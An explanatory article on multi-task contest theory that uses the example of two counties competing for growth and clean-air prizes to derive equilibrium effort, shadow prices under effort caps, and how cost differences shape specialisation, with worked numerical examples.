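# Contests over several tasks: how competitors with different costs divide their effort

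## What is a multi-task contest, and what does each competitor choose?

A contest is a game in which competitors spend effort they cannot recover to raise their chance of winning a prize. Economists apply the idea to lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, election campaigns, sport and promotion inside firms, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note in their review, *Contest Functions*. In a multi-task contest, the same competitors meet on several tasks at once. Each task has its own prize, and each competitor's cost of effort varies by task. Examples include two parties competing for many legislative seats and two firms advertising in many regions. Each competitor chooses how much effort to make in total and how to divide it among the tasks, knowing that its rivals face the same decision.

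### Two counties and two prizes

Suppose a province ranks two counties, A and B, on economic growth and on clean air, and rewards the county that comes first in each ranking. Zhang (2023), in *Contest in Multitasking*, used this kind of model to study how county officials in China are assessed. There, the reward for first place may be a promotion or a better chance of one.

The counties are the competitors, and k stands for either of them. Growth is task 1 and clean air is task 2, and i stands for either task. County k puts effort e_ik into task i, so e_1A is county A's effort on growth. Effort may be money, staff or an official's working hours, as long as the county cannot get it back whether it wins or loses. E_i is the counties' total effort on task i. The winner of task i receives a prize worth y_i, and P_ik is county k's chance of winning it.

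A county with a port and heavy industry may find growth easy and clean air hard. The cost coefficient c_ik measures how costly effort on task i is for county k. Zhang uses quadratic costs, under which effort e_ik costs c_ik·e_ik²/2. The marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of effort, is then c_ik·e_ik, which rises with effort. With linear costs, every unit costs the same amount, c_ik.

County k's payoff is what it expects to win minus what its effort costs, added up over the tasks:

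U_k = Σ_i P_ik·y_i − Σ_i c_ik·e_ik²/2

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, let each prize be worth 20. County A has a cost coefficient of 1 for growth and 2 for clean air, while county B has 2 for growth and 1 for clean air. A puts 3 units of effort into growth and 1 into clean air, and B puts 2 into growth and 3 into clean air. Suppose for now that a county's chance of winning a task equals its share of the effort there. A then has a 3/5 chance of winning growth and a 1/4 chance of winning clean air, so it expects prizes worth 12 + 5 = 17. Its effort costs 4.5 + 1 = 5.5, which leaves a payoff of 11.5. B expects prizes worth 23 and its effort costs 8.5, so its payoff is 14.5. A is the favourite on growth, because its chance of winning is above one half, and the underdog on clean air.

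A also has a comparative advantage in growth, because its cost relative to B's is lower for growth (1 against 2) than for clean air (2 against 1). A county can have a comparative advantage even if its costs are higher than its rival's on both tasks. If A's coefficients were 4 for growth and 8 for clean air, its cost would be twice B's for growth and eight times B's for clean air, so its comparative advantage would still be in growth.

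The payoff formula assumes that a county cares only about the average value of what it wins, which economists call risk neutrality. Robson (2005), in *Multi-Item Contests*, derives the same sum of chances times prizes for risk-neutral players whose results in different contests are statistically independent. The sum holds even without independence, because expected values add up even if luck in growth and luck in clean air tend to go together. The formula also assumes separate prizes, each won on one task alone. If a province instead combined the two results to award a single prize, a county's effort on clean air would help it towards the same reward as its effort on growth.

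Finally, a county may face an effort cap, which is the most effort a competitor can spend over all tasks together. Zhang sets it at 1 for everyone. The value to county k of an extra unit of available effort is called the shadow price, written λ_k. It is positive if the cap binds and zero if the county would stop short of the cap anyway.

### What counts as a solution

A's best plan depends on B's, and B's depends on A's. Analysts therefore usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each competitor, such that no competitor could do better by changing only its own plan. The competitors don't need to agree on these plans.

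The plans in the example fail this test. When B puts 2 units into growth, A's 3 units there earn it 12 − 4.5 = 7.5. If A put in only 2 units, its chance of winning would fall to one half, but it would earn 10 − 2 = 8. For these prizes and costs, and with no cap on effort, each county in equilibrium puts about 2.2 units into its lower-cost task and 1.6 into the other. Each then has about a 59% chance of winning its lower-cost task. Each county's total effort is about 3.8 units, so a cap of 5 would change nothing, while a cap of 3 would limit both counties.

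### Three ways to turn effort into rank

So far, each county's chance of winning has equaled its share of effort. This is one of three common rules, and the choice of rule affects how hard the counties work and whether they settle on definite efforts.

Under the **share rule**, also known as the lottery or simple Tullock rule, the chance of winning is

P_ik = e_ik / E_i

Effort works like raffle tickets. If A holds three tickets for growth and B holds two, A wins with a chance of 60%. If nobody makes any effort, the usual convention gives everyone an equal chance. The general Tullock rule raises each effort to a power r, the discriminatory power:

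P_ik = e_ik^r / Σ_j e_ij^r

where the sum runs over all competitors j. With r at 1/2, A's three units against B's two win 55% of the time; with r at 2 they win 69% of the time, and with r at 10, 98%. Jia and colleagues read the exponent as a measure of how noisy the contest is. As it approaches zero the result becomes a draw by lot in which effort counts for nothing, and as it grows without limit the larger effort wins for certain.

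**Noisy ranking** starts from performance. County k's performance on a task is its effort plus a random shock, and the higher performance wins. For two counties,

P_1A = G(e_1A − e_1B)

where G(x) is the probability that B's shock exceeds A's by less than x. This is the tournament of Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. Only the order of the results matters in it; a county that wins by a mile receives the same prize as one that wins by an inch. If each shock follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, A's three units beat B's two with a chance of 64%.

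**Exact ranking**, also called the all-pay auction, removes the shocks. P_1A is 1 if e_1A is larger than e_1B, one half if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. A's three units of effort always beat B's two, and B still bears the cost of its effort.

The table puts the original efforts through each rule, then adds one unit to both, then doubles both.

| Rule | A's chance of winning on growth | Efforts 3 and 2 | Efforts 4 and 3 | Efforts 6 and 4 |
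|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rule | e_1A / (e_1A + e_1B) | 60% | 57% | 60% |
| Tullock rule, r = 2 | e_1A² / (e_1A² + e_1B²) | 69% | 64% | 69% |
| Noisy ranking, normal shocks | G(e_1A − e_1B) | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| Exact ranking | 1, ½ or 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the Tullock rule, the odds of winning depend on the ratio of the two efforts, so doubling both efforts leaves the odds unchanged. With additive shocks, the odds depend on the difference between the efforts instead. Hirshleifer compared the ratio and difference forms in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* for conflicts ranging from wars to lawsuits.

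The rules also differ in whether they allow an equilibrium in which each county chooses a definite effort. Under exact ranking, efforts of 3 by A and 2 by B cannot last, because A would do better to cut its effort to just above 2, and B would do better to go just above 3 or give up. In equilibrium, the counties instead choose their efforts at random, with probabilities that neither can improve on given the other's. Luck in the result can remove this problem, but Lazear and Rosen point out that their tournament has an equilibrium in definite efforts only if chance plays a large enough part.

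### Why the share rule describes a noisy ranking

A raffle looks like an odd model of a government league table, because the province ranks the two counties by their measured growth rather than by drawing tickets. If we took the share rule as a literal ranking of efforts, it would be wrong 40% of the time in the example, since B wins that often with the smaller effort.

The randomness lies in how effort turns into a measured result. Suppose, in an innovation contest, that each competitor's effort buys a number of independent ideas, and the competitor with the best idea wins. If A draws three ideas and B draws two from the same pool, each of the five is equally likely to be the best, so A wins with probability 3/5. This is the share rule, even though the judge ranks the ideas perfectly. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024) present this derivation in *Tournaments with a Standard*, along with another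 based on patent races, in which each firm's breakthrough arrives at a random time and the earliest one wins.

Fu and Lu (2008), in *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests*, state the link in a form that fits the counties directly. Let the province rank counties by

log(performance) = log(effort) + shock

where the shocks are independent and follow the type I extreme-value, or Gumbel, distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the lucky side. The chance of coming first is then exactly e_ik / E_i, for any number of competitors. In ordinary units, performance is effort multiplied by luck. Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, obtained the ratio form from multiplicative luck as well, using a distribution called the inverse exponential. The discriminatory power fits into the same picture: dividing every shock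 in the equation by r turns the share rule into the Tullock rule with exponent r, so a high r means little luck.

The equivalence depends on the shape of the shocks, and nobody has shown that luck in county growth figures follows a Gumbel curve. The share rule is popular in large part because it is convenient. Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest "additive"?*, prove that contests with additive and multiplicative luck are equivalent, provided the cost of effort is converted too. Quadratic costs under the share rule become exponentially rising costs once effort is measured in logs, so a result for the share rule with quadratic costs does not directly apply to an additive noisy ranking with quadratic costs.

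In some applications, luck plays no role and competitors divide the prize. Hirshleifer notes that success in contest models can mean the share of a prize won as well as the probability of winning it. The calculations are the same in both cases for a risk-neutral county, because it values 60% of a prize and a 60% chance of it equally.

### Three ways to charge for effort

The payoff formula above uses a **separate cost for each task**. If A puts 3 units into growth, its marginal cost there is 3, however much effort it puts into clean air. This suits a county whose growth and environment offices have their own staff and difficulties. If costs and prizes are separate and there is no effort cap, the counties are in effect playing two independent contests.

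With **one cost on total effort**, the tasks draw on the same hours. For example, county k's cost might be c_k·(e_1k + e_2k)²/2. If A's coefficient is 1 and it puts 3 units into growth and 1 into clean air, its marginal cost is 4 on either task, because the same people do both and tire as total effort rises. This link between tasks requires marginal cost to rise with total effort. If every unit costs the same, effort on one task does not raise the cost of effort on another. This is the case in Snyder's 1989 model of parties competing for legislative seats, which Robson discusses, where resources are available in any amount at a constant marginal cost.

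When a single cost covers all effort, a model has to include a county's strengths in particular tasks some other way, usually as a weight on its effort in the ranking rule. If A's work on growth were twice as effective as B's, its 3 units would count as 6 against B's 2, and its chance would be 75%. The organiser can also set weights. In Zhang's model, the province can give more weight to the efforts of competitors with high costs, and counting B's 2 units as 3 would make the growth contest even. A change balances the contest when it brings the competitors' overall chances closer to even.

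With a **fixed budget that has no other use**, the payoff has no cost term. County k's efforts must add up to its budget R_k, and its payoff is Σ_i P_ik·y_i. This is Robson's model. Leftover budget is worth nothing, so each county spends everything, and when it spends a unit on growth, it gives up only the clean air that unit could have produced. Under an effort cap, by contrast, a county still incurs a cost for each unit and may stop before reaching the cap.

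### Where the models came from

The fixed-budget version is the oldest. Robson traces the problem of competing on several fronts to Tukey in 1949 and the "Blotto" games, in which two commanders divide their forces among battlefields and whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it. Friedman, who worked for M & M's Candies, applied game theory to the problem of dividing advertising money among areas and media in *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures* (1958). Friedman assumed that firms attract customers in proportion to their share of the advertising, a rule later named after Tullock. According to Robson, economists who studied rent-seeking almost entirely overlooked this work.

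Rent-seeking is the spending of resources to win a favour, such as a monopoly licence, from someone with the power to grant it. Gordon Tullock's 1980 model of rent-seeking made the ratio rule with an exponent standard in economics, and Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, counts Tullock's papers of 1967 and 1980 among the field's founding works. In 1981, Lazear and Rosen approached contests from labour economics. They wanted to explain why a vice-president's pay might triple on the day of promotion to president, even though no one's skills grow that much in a day. They argued that the president's salary is a prize that keeps everyone below working for it.

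These strands mostly represented task-specific strengths as weights in the ranking rule, or left them out. Zhang combined a different cost coefficient for every competitor on every task with separate first-place prizes, the share rule and an effort cap in one model. Zhang first says that the model needs no hard limit, because competitors stop once another unit of effort costs more than it can be expected to win, but then limits each competitor's total effort to 1. The two descriptions agree only when the cap does not bind, and in that case the tasks are unconnected.

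## How does a competitor divide effort among the tasks?

A competitor divides its effort so that the last unit of effort on each task it enters brings the same net return. If an extra day's work on growth brings a county a higher net return than an extra day on clean air, the county gains by moving days from clean air to growth until the two returns are equal. Zhang uses this idea to derive formulas for effort and the chance of winning, assuming the share rule, a quadratic cost for each task and an effort cap. To hold in general, the formulas need two more conditions, one for when the cap does not bind and one for when a competitor puts no effort into a task.

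### The condition for a best plan

County k takes the other counties' efforts as given. It chooses its own efforts to make

Σ_i (y_i·e_ik/E_i − c_ik·e_ik²/2)

as large as possible, with no effort below zero and a total no greater than T. Here T stands for the effort cap.

The usual tool for such a problem is a Lagrangian, which drops the cap and charges for effort instead:

L_k = Σ_i (y_i·e_ik/E_i − c_ik·e_ik²/2) + λ_k·(T − Σ_i e_ik)

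The charge per unit of effort is the shadow price, λ_k. At the right λ_k, a county with no cap would choose the same efforts as the capped county. *Strategic Coalitions in Networked Contest Games* (Díaz-García, Bullo and Marden, 2024) uses the same equivalence for players with limited budgets, replacing each budget with unlimited funds and a fee of λ on every unit spent.

The next step is to ask what one more unit of effort on task i does to L_k. The extra unit raises both the county's own effort and the total, so its chance e_ik/E_i rises at the rate (E_i − e_ik)/E_i². At the best plan the gain and the charges cancel out:

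y_i·(E_i − e_ik)/E_i² − c_ik·e_ik − λ_k = 0

The prize term, y_i·(1 − P_ik)/E_i, is what another unit of effort adds to the county's expected winnings on task i. It is small if the county is already likely to win or if a lot of effort has already gone into the task. The term c_ik·e_ik is the marginal cost, and λ_k is what the unit could have earned on another task. The last unit of effort must add enough to expected winnings to cover its marginal cost plus the value of the scarce capacity it uses.

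The shadow price λ_k has no task subscript because a county has one stock of effort for all its tasks. This shared stock is the only link between the tasks in the model. A county with a binding cap shifts effort between growth and clean air until the prize gain minus the marginal cost equals λ_k on both tasks.

In the opening example, A originally planned 3 units for growth against B's 2, which fails this condition. Another unit would have added 20 × 2/25 = 1.6 to A's expected winnings at a marginal cost of 3.

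A plan that meets the condition on every task is the best reply to the rivals' efforts, as long as every task has at least one active rival. Each further unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning than the one before and costs more, so the payoff has a single peak. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024) verify this for a single contest in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, and the argument extends to several tasks because the payoff is a sum over tasks.

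### Slack caps and abandoned tasks

Zhang writes the cap as an equation in which each competitor's efforts add up to exactly 1. If a county can stop short of the cap, the solution must also require that λ_k is never negative and is zero whenever the county's total effort is below T.

Zhang also applies the condition to every task, as if every competitor entered them all. A county that puts no effort into task i has a marginal cost of zero there, and its first unit would earn y_i/E_i. It stays out if that unit is worth at least as much elsewhere, which means that

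λ_k·E_i ≥ y_i

Deng, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Competition among Pairwise Lottery Contests*, prove the matching pair of conditions for competitors whose effort is capped but has no cost, and who meet two at a time under the share rule. The textbook method does not apply directly because, when neither rival is making any effort, even the smallest effort by one raises that rival's chance of winning from one half to certainty.

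In an example calculated from these conditions, three counties each have an effort cap of 1. The prize is 9 for growth and 1 for clean air. A's cost coefficient on growth is 0.5, while B's and C's are 20; on clean air all three have a coefficient of 1. In equilibrium, A puts its full unit of effort into growth. B and C each put 0.25 into growth and 0.5 into clean air, which leaves them below the cap. At the margin, effort on growth adds 2 per unit to A's expected winnings and costs 0.5, so A's shadow price is 1.5. Effort on clean air would at first earn A only 1 per unit, so A puts none there. Putting these values into Zhang's formula for the chance of winning, without allowing for zero effort, would give A a chance of minus 25% on clean air.

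A's cost coefficient on clean air does not affect its decision to stay out of that task, because under quadratic costs the marginal cost of effort is near zero when effort is near zero. Zhang remarks that a competitor with a high enough cost coefficient may rationally make no effort, but in Zhang's model this can happen only if the cap binds. A county whose cap does not bind puts some effort into every task, but only a little into those where its costs are high.

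With linear costs, by contrast, even the first unit of effort is costly. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, show that if there are enough low-cost competitors, all the others stay out. Suppose three competitors each have a cost of 1 per unit of effort. Their total effort equals two thirds of the prize's value, so an outsider's first unit would earn 1.5. A competitor whose unit cost is 1.6 therefore does not enter.

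In Zhang's model with only two competitors, neither abandons a task. If A left clean air to B, B could cut its effort there to almost nothing and still win, so A would gain by returning. This argument relies on effort in one task not affecting the other. *Interconnected Contests* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou, 2025) studies contests in which effort on one battlefield can also count on a neighbouring one. In its two-battlefield example, once this spillover is large enough for one player, the other player gives up the battlefield that receives it.

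### The chance of winning a task

Solving the condition for e_ik and dividing by E_i gives Zhang's formula for the chance of winning, with the case of zero effort added:

P_ik = (y_i − λ_k·E_i)/(y_i + c_ik·E_i²) if λ_k·E_i < y_i, and 0 otherwise

The county's effort is then e_ik = P_ik·E_i. For a given total effort on the task, a county's chance of winning is lower if its cost coefficient is higher or if its capacity is more valuable elsewhere. Rivals affect a county's effort only through the total effort E_i. For example, a county facing one strong rival chooses the same effort as a county facing five weak ones if E_i, the prize, their costs and their shadow prices are the same.

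Zhang states that in the single-task model, where λ_k is zero, a competitor's effort falls as total effort rises. The formula supports this only for a competitor with less than an even chance of winning. Effort in this model is y_i·E_i/(y_i + c_ik·E_i²), which rises with E_i as long as c_ik·E_i² is below y_i. This condition holds when the competitor's chance is above one half, so a favourite increases effort as total effort rises.

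### Finding total efforts and shadow prices

The formula contains two kinds of unknown, the total effort on each task and the shadow price of each competitor. Someone must win each task, so the chances there add up to one:

Σ_k P_ik = 1 for every task i

Each competitor's efforts must also respect the cap:

Σ_i P_ik·E_i = T if λ_k > 0, and Σ_i P_ik·E_i ≤ T if λ_k = 0

Each task gives one equation and each competitor gives one condition, which matches the number of unknowns. With ten counties competing over five tasks, we solve for five totals and ten shadow prices instead of fifty separate efforts.

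Suppose we know the shadow prices. If E_i is close to zero, the formula gives every county a chance close to one, so the chances add up to far more than one. As E_i rises, each chance falls to zero or towards it, so the sum equals one at exactly one value of E_i. Cornes and Hartley developed this method for single contests with convex costs, meaning costs that rise at least in proportion to effort. They call the curve that links a competitor's chance to total effort the competitor's share function. Adding a charge of λ_k per unit keeps the cost convex, so the method works for each task in Zhang's model.

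The remaining job is to find the shadow prices, which a computer can do by trial and correction:

1. Set every λ_k to zero.
2. For each task, find the E_i at which the chances add up to one. If the sum is above one, raise E_i; if it is below one, lower it.
3. Multiply each chance by E_i to get the efforts, and add up each competitor's efforts over all tasks.
4. Raise λ_k a little for each competitor whose total is above T. Lower it a little, though never below zero, for each competitor whose total is below T.
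5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every competitor uses exactly T, or uses less and has a shadow price of zero.

If no competitor's total effort exceeds T on the first pass, the caps don't bind and the procedure stops. Deng and colleagues use a procedure of this kind, which they compare to a market where prices rise for goods in short supply. It works because a rise in shadow prices reduces the effort that competitors want to make. More exactly, if we multiply the change in each competitor's shadow price by the change in its total effort, the sum of these products is never positive. Quadratic costs preserve this property, so the procedure converges as long as the corrections are small enough.

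In a single contest, efforts settle if competitors take turns moving a small part of the way toward their best replies to the others' latest efforts. Elkind and colleagues warn that efforts can fail to settle if competitors with different costs move all the way at each turn. They argue that real competitors often adjust gradually, since a firm cannot hire or dismiss its researchers overnight. This gives some reason to expect equilibrium efforts even from competitors who have never solved the equations, at least when the caps are slack and each task is a separate contest.

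In *Networks in Conflict*, Xu, Zenou and Zhou (2019) study a broad class of contests with many players and many battles, in which a cap amounts to an infinite cost on any effort beyond it. They prove that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, and that there is only one if marginal costs rise steadily enough with effort, as quadratic costs do. Uniqueness matters because the procedure would be of little use if it could end at several different answers. Their proof allows for players who abandon some battles.

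### Two competitors with slack caps

With two competitors and no binding cap, we can solve the model by hand. Both shadow prices are zero, so each task is a separate contest. On growth, task 1, the conditions for A and B are

y_1·e_1B/E_1² = c_1A·e_1A

y_1·e_1A/E_1² = c_1B·e_1B

Multiplying each equation by that county's own effort makes the left-hand sides identical, since both become y_1·e_1A·e_1B/E_1², or y_1·P_1A·P_1B. The right-hand sides must therefore be equal too:

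c_1A·e_1A² = c_1B·e_1B² = y_1·P_1A·P_1B

A's cost of effort on growth is half of c_1A·e_1A², so the two counties bear the same total cost on the task, and the county for which effort is less costly exerts more of it. The totals are equal because the counties are competing for the same prize, and one county's chance of winning rises by as much as the other's falls. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) finds the same equality in contests with linear costs.

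Equal spending means that e_1A/e_1B = √(c_1B/c_1A), which gives A's chance of winning:

P_1A = √c_1B/(√c_1A + √c_1B)

Putting this back into the equations gives total effort:

E_1 = √y_1/(c_1A·c_1B)^(1/4)

Zhang's expression for total effort in a single task with two competitors reduces to this one when the prize is 1. These formulas also produce the equilibrium given earlier for the opening example.

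The square roots soften the effect of cost differences. A county whose cost coefficient is four times its rival's wins a third of the time, and one whose coefficient is a hundred times its rival's wins one time in eleven. The prize does not affect either county's chance of winning, because a larger prize raises both efforts in the same proportion. Total effort rises with the square root of the prize, so doubling the prize adds about 41%. Total effort depends on the two cost coefficients only through their product, so a pair with coefficients 1 and 4 makes the same total effort as a pair with 2 and 2.

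Fan and colleagues explain the square root with a change of units. If we measure effort by its square, quadratic costs become linear and the share rule becomes a Tullock rule with a discriminatory power of 1/2. The same step shows that, with quadratic costs and any Tullock rule of discriminatory power r, the odds of A beating B on growth are (c_1B/c_1A)^(r/2). An equilibrium in which neither competitor randomizes exists for every pair of costs if r is at most 2. At r = 2, a county whose cost coefficient on growth is a quarter of its rival's wins on growth 80% of the time, compared with 67% under the share rule (r = 1).

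The equal-spending equation also shows how a county divides its effort when caps are slack:

e_ik = √(y_i·P_iA·P_iB/c_ik)

Effort on a task rises with the prize and falls with the county's own cost. It also rises as the contest becomes more even, because P_iA·P_iB is largest when both chances are one half. Under linear costs, the formula is y_i·P_iA·P_iB/c_ik, without the square root, so differences in prizes and costs affect the division more strongly.

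### An example with opposite strengths

Suppose two counties have opposite strengths. County A has a cost coefficient of 1 for growth and 4 for clean air, county B has 4 for growth and 1 for clean air, and each prize is worth 1. The figures below are calculated from the conditions above, not taken from Zhang, and assume that both counties face the same cap.

When the caps don't bind, the square roots of the cost coefficients are 1 and 2, so each county wins its lower-cost task with probability 2/3. Total effort on each task is 1/4^(1/4), or 0.707. Each county therefore puts 0.471 into its lower-cost task and 0.236 into the other. On growth, A's effort costs 1 × 0.471²/2 = 0.111 and B's costs 4 × 0.236²/2 = 0.111, which satisfies the equal-spending condition.

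Each county's efforts add up to 0.707, so Zhang's cap of 1 would not bind here. If we forced the efforts to add up to 1, the equations would give 0.714 on the lower-cost task, 0.286 on the other and a shadow price of −0.43. The negative shadow price means that the last unit of effort on either task would cost 0.43 more than it earns, so each county would want to cut back.

Now lower the cap to 0.5. The counties mirror each other, so total effort on each task is also 0.5. Let x be a county's effort on its cheap task, which leaves 0.5 − x for the other. The two conditions are

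(0.5 − x)/0.25 − x = λ on the cheap task

x/0.25 − 4·(0.5 − x) = λ on the other

The equations simplify to 2 − 5x = λ and 8x − 2 = λ, so x = 4/13 and λ = 6/13. Each county puts 0.308 into its cheap task and 0.192 into the other, and its shadow price is 0.46. Each county's chance of winning its cheap task falls from 0.667 to 0.615.

The trial-and-correction procedure reaches the same point. At a shadow price of zero, each county would exert 0.707 units of effort, which is too much. A price of 0.3 lowers this to 0.56, still too much, and a price of 0.6 lowers it to 0.455, which is too little. At a price of 0.46, each county's total effort is 0.5.

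| Cap for each county | Effort on cheap task | Effort on other task | Shadow price | Chance of winning cheap task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 or more | 0.471 | 0.236 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.215 | 0.21 | 64.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.308 | 0.192 | 0.46 | 61.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.135 | 0.115 | 1.70 | 54.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 4.88 | 50.7% |

### Why scarcity makes the counties specialise less

In this example, a county that is short of capacity spreads its effort more evenly across the tasks instead of concentrating on what it does best. When the caps do not bind, it puts two thirds of its effort into its low-cost task. With a cap of 0.1, it divides its effort almost equally.

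To see why, suppose both counties responded to the cap of 0.5 by cutting every effort in the same proportion. Each would then put 0.333 into its cheap task and 0.167 into the other. With less effort on each task, one more unit raises the chance of winning by more. The marginal return would be 0.667 on the cheap task and 1.333 on the other, where the county is the underdog and has more to gain. Marginal costs would have fallen to 0.333 and 0.667. The net return would therefore be 0.333 on the cheap task and 0.667 on the other, so each county would move effort out of its cheap task until the two net returns were equal at 0.46.

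The same result follows from comparing what a unit of effort really costs each county. Dziubiński and colleagues show that, in their model, the odds of winning a battlefield are the inverse of the ratio of the players' effective marginal costs, which allow for spillovers. In Zhang's model the effective marginal cost is the direct marginal cost plus the shadow price, and for two competitors

P_1A/P_1B = (c_1B·e_1B + λ_B)/(c_1A·e_1A + λ_A)

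When the caps are slack, the effective marginal costs on growth are 0.943 for B and 0.471 for A, so the odds are 2 to 1 in A's favour. Under the cap of 0.5, the direct marginal costs are 0.769 and 0.308, and adding the shadow price of 0.46 to each gives 1.23 and 0.77. The odds fall to 1.6 to 1 because adding the same amount to two unequal costs brings their ratio closer to one. As the cap tightens further, direct costs shrink with effort while the shadow price grows, and the counties behave almost as if they had a fixed budget and no costs.

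Once the cap binds, the two counties no longer spend equal amounts. A spends 0.047 on growth and B spends 0.074. The amounts are equal only if we also include the cost of using scarce capacity, by multiplying each county's effort by its effective marginal cost.

The cap leaves both counties better off, because each still expects to win prizes worth 1 in total while its costs fall from 0.222 to 0.121. The shadow price is still positive because it measures what A would gain from a little more capacity if B's efforts stayed the same. When both caps rise together, each county's extra effort cancels out the other's, and both counties' costs rise.

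A cap on A alone has a different effect, because the shadow price then enters only A's side of the ratio. If A's total effort is capped at 0.5 and B has no binding cap, A puts 0.323 into growth and 0.177 into clean air. A's chance of winning falls from 67% to 57% on growth and from 33% to 28% on clean air, so its expected winnings fall from 1 prize to about 0.85.

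## Do competitors put most effort into their cheapest tasks?

In the example with opposite strengths, each county put more effort into its cheaper task at every level of the cap. Zhang treats this as a general pattern, writing that competitors "tend to choose tasks that require minimal marginal cost". Under quadratic costs the first unit of effort costs almost nothing on any task, so the claim must be about the cost coefficients: a county works hardest where its coefficient is lowest. This is true if its rivals' costs are the same on every task, but it can be false if they differ, because a county gains little by working hard on a task that nobody contests.

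### When a lower cost brings more effort

Zhang bases the claim on the effort formula from the previous section, which implies that a lower c_ik means more effort and a better chance of winning when the prize, total effort and shadow price are held fixed.

Two counties competing on the same task face the same prize and the same total effort. The county with the lower coefficient puts in more effort if their shadow prices are equal, but may not if they differ. For example, on a task with a prize of 1 and a total effort of 1, a county with a coefficient of 1 and a slack cap, and so a shadow price of 0, puts in 0.5. A county with a coefficient of 0.5 and a shadow price of 0.4 puts in only 0.4, because its capacity is worth more on other tasks.

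However, the claim compares one county's effort on two tasks, and total effort, which depends on the rivals' costs as well as the county's own, usually differs between tasks. With two counties and slack caps, if B's coefficient and the prize are the same on both tasks, A puts more effort into the task where its own coefficient is lower. Halving A's coefficient raises its effort by 19% to 68%, and the increase is larger when A starts as a clear underdog.

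### A cheap task that nobody contests

Now let B's costs differ between the tasks. Each prize is worth 1 and the caps are slack. On growth, both counties have a coefficient of 1. On clean air, A's coefficient is 0.25 and B's is 10,000. These numbers are invented to make the effect easy to see, and the results follow from the earlier two-county formulas.

A puts 0.50 into growth and about 0.14 into clean air, although clean air is its cheaper task. B puts only 0.0007 into clean air, so 0.14 is enough for A to win there 99.5% of the time. If A raised its effort on clean air to 0.5, its marginal gain in expected winnings would be 0.003, far below its marginal cost of 0.125.

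Clean air is still the more profitable task for A, which earns 0.99 there after costs, compared with 0.375 on growth. A low cost makes a task profitable, but the return on further effort depends on whether the result is still in doubt.

The table keeps A's coefficient on clean air at 0.25 and varies B's, with no cap on effort.

| B's coefficient on clean air | A's effort | B's effort | A's chance of winning | Cost borne by each county |
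|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 67% | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.080 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 91% | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 95% | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.0007 | 99.5% | 0.002 |

Under quadratic costs, A puts less effort into clean air than the 0.50 it puts into growth only when B's clean-air coefficient exceeds about 48, or 194 times A's, so Zhang's claim holds even when rivals differ quite a lot. Under linear costs, a smaller difference can overturn it. With A's two coefficients unchanged and B's growth coefficient still 1, A puts more effort into growth than into clean air if B's clean-air coefficient is 14 times A's.

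A binding cap strengthens the effect in this example. If each county's total effort is capped at 0.5, A puts about 0.42 into growth and 0.08 into clean air. The shadow price of A's cap is then 0.17, which is small compared with A's direct marginal cost on growth but much larger than its direct marginal cost on clean air.

The argument assumes that A foresees how little B will do, but real favourites may not. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) reports that the abler contestant's effort rose in uneven contests, whereas the two-player model predicts a fall. Abler contestants may fail to anticipate their rivals' drop in effort, but that would explain unchanged effort better than an increase.

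### Equal spending buys unequal effort

The last column of the table gives only one figure per row because two rivals with slack caps bear the same cost on each task, as the previous section showed. The county with the lower cost coefficient exerts more effort for that cost. When B's coefficient is 4, for instance, both counties bear a cost of 0.08, but A exerts four times as much effort as B.

What each county spends depends on the prize and on how even the contest is. Reichel (2025), in *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision*, derives the relation for triathletes, whose costs in the later stages depend on how much they sheltered behind others during the swim. In the notation used here,

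c_ik·e_ik² = y_i·P_ik·(1 − P_ik)

The cost is half this amount. With two competitors, this is again the equal-spending condition, and in an even contest each spends an eighth of the prize.

The claim that competitors favor their cheapest tasks is even less accurate for spending than for effort. With equal prizes, A spends more on whichever task is more evenly matched, regardless of its own cost level. In the example with opposite strengths, each county puts twice as much effort into its cheap task as into its expensive one, but spends 0.111 on each. In the clean-air example, A spends 50 times as much on growth as on its cheaper task. An observer who saw only the counties' budgets could tell which tasks were closely fought, but not which county was better at them.

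With linear costs, the equality takes a simpler form:

c_iA·e_iA = c_iB·e_iB = y_i·P_iA·P_iB

With linear costs, if A's unit cost is half of B's, A makes twice the effort and wins two times in three. With quadratic costs, the same cost ratio gives A a 59% chance of winning. Fan and colleagues show that their change of units works for costs that rise with any power of effort. If cost is proportional to effort raised to the power γ, the share rule gives A odds of (c_iB/c_iA)^(1/γ), so a cost advantage improves the odds less when costs rise more steeply.

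Equal spending can also arise without the share rule. In *Simple Equilibria in General Contests*, Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2019) study two competitors whose performance is skill multiplied by effort, where skill is a random draw that neither sees in advance. If costs are proportional to a power of effort, the ratio of the two efforts depends only on the ratio of the costs, and calculating it gives equal spending again. This holds even if one competitor draws its skill from a better distribution.

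The result changes when luck is additive, because an extra unit of effort by either county then shifts the gap in performance by the same amount and raises that county's chance of winning equally. Their marginal costs are therefore equal in equilibrium. With quadratic costs and coefficients of 1 for A and 4 for B, A makes four times B's effort, at four times the cost. This assumes there is enough luck for an equilibrium in which neither county randomizes its effort.

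### Absolute and comparative advantage

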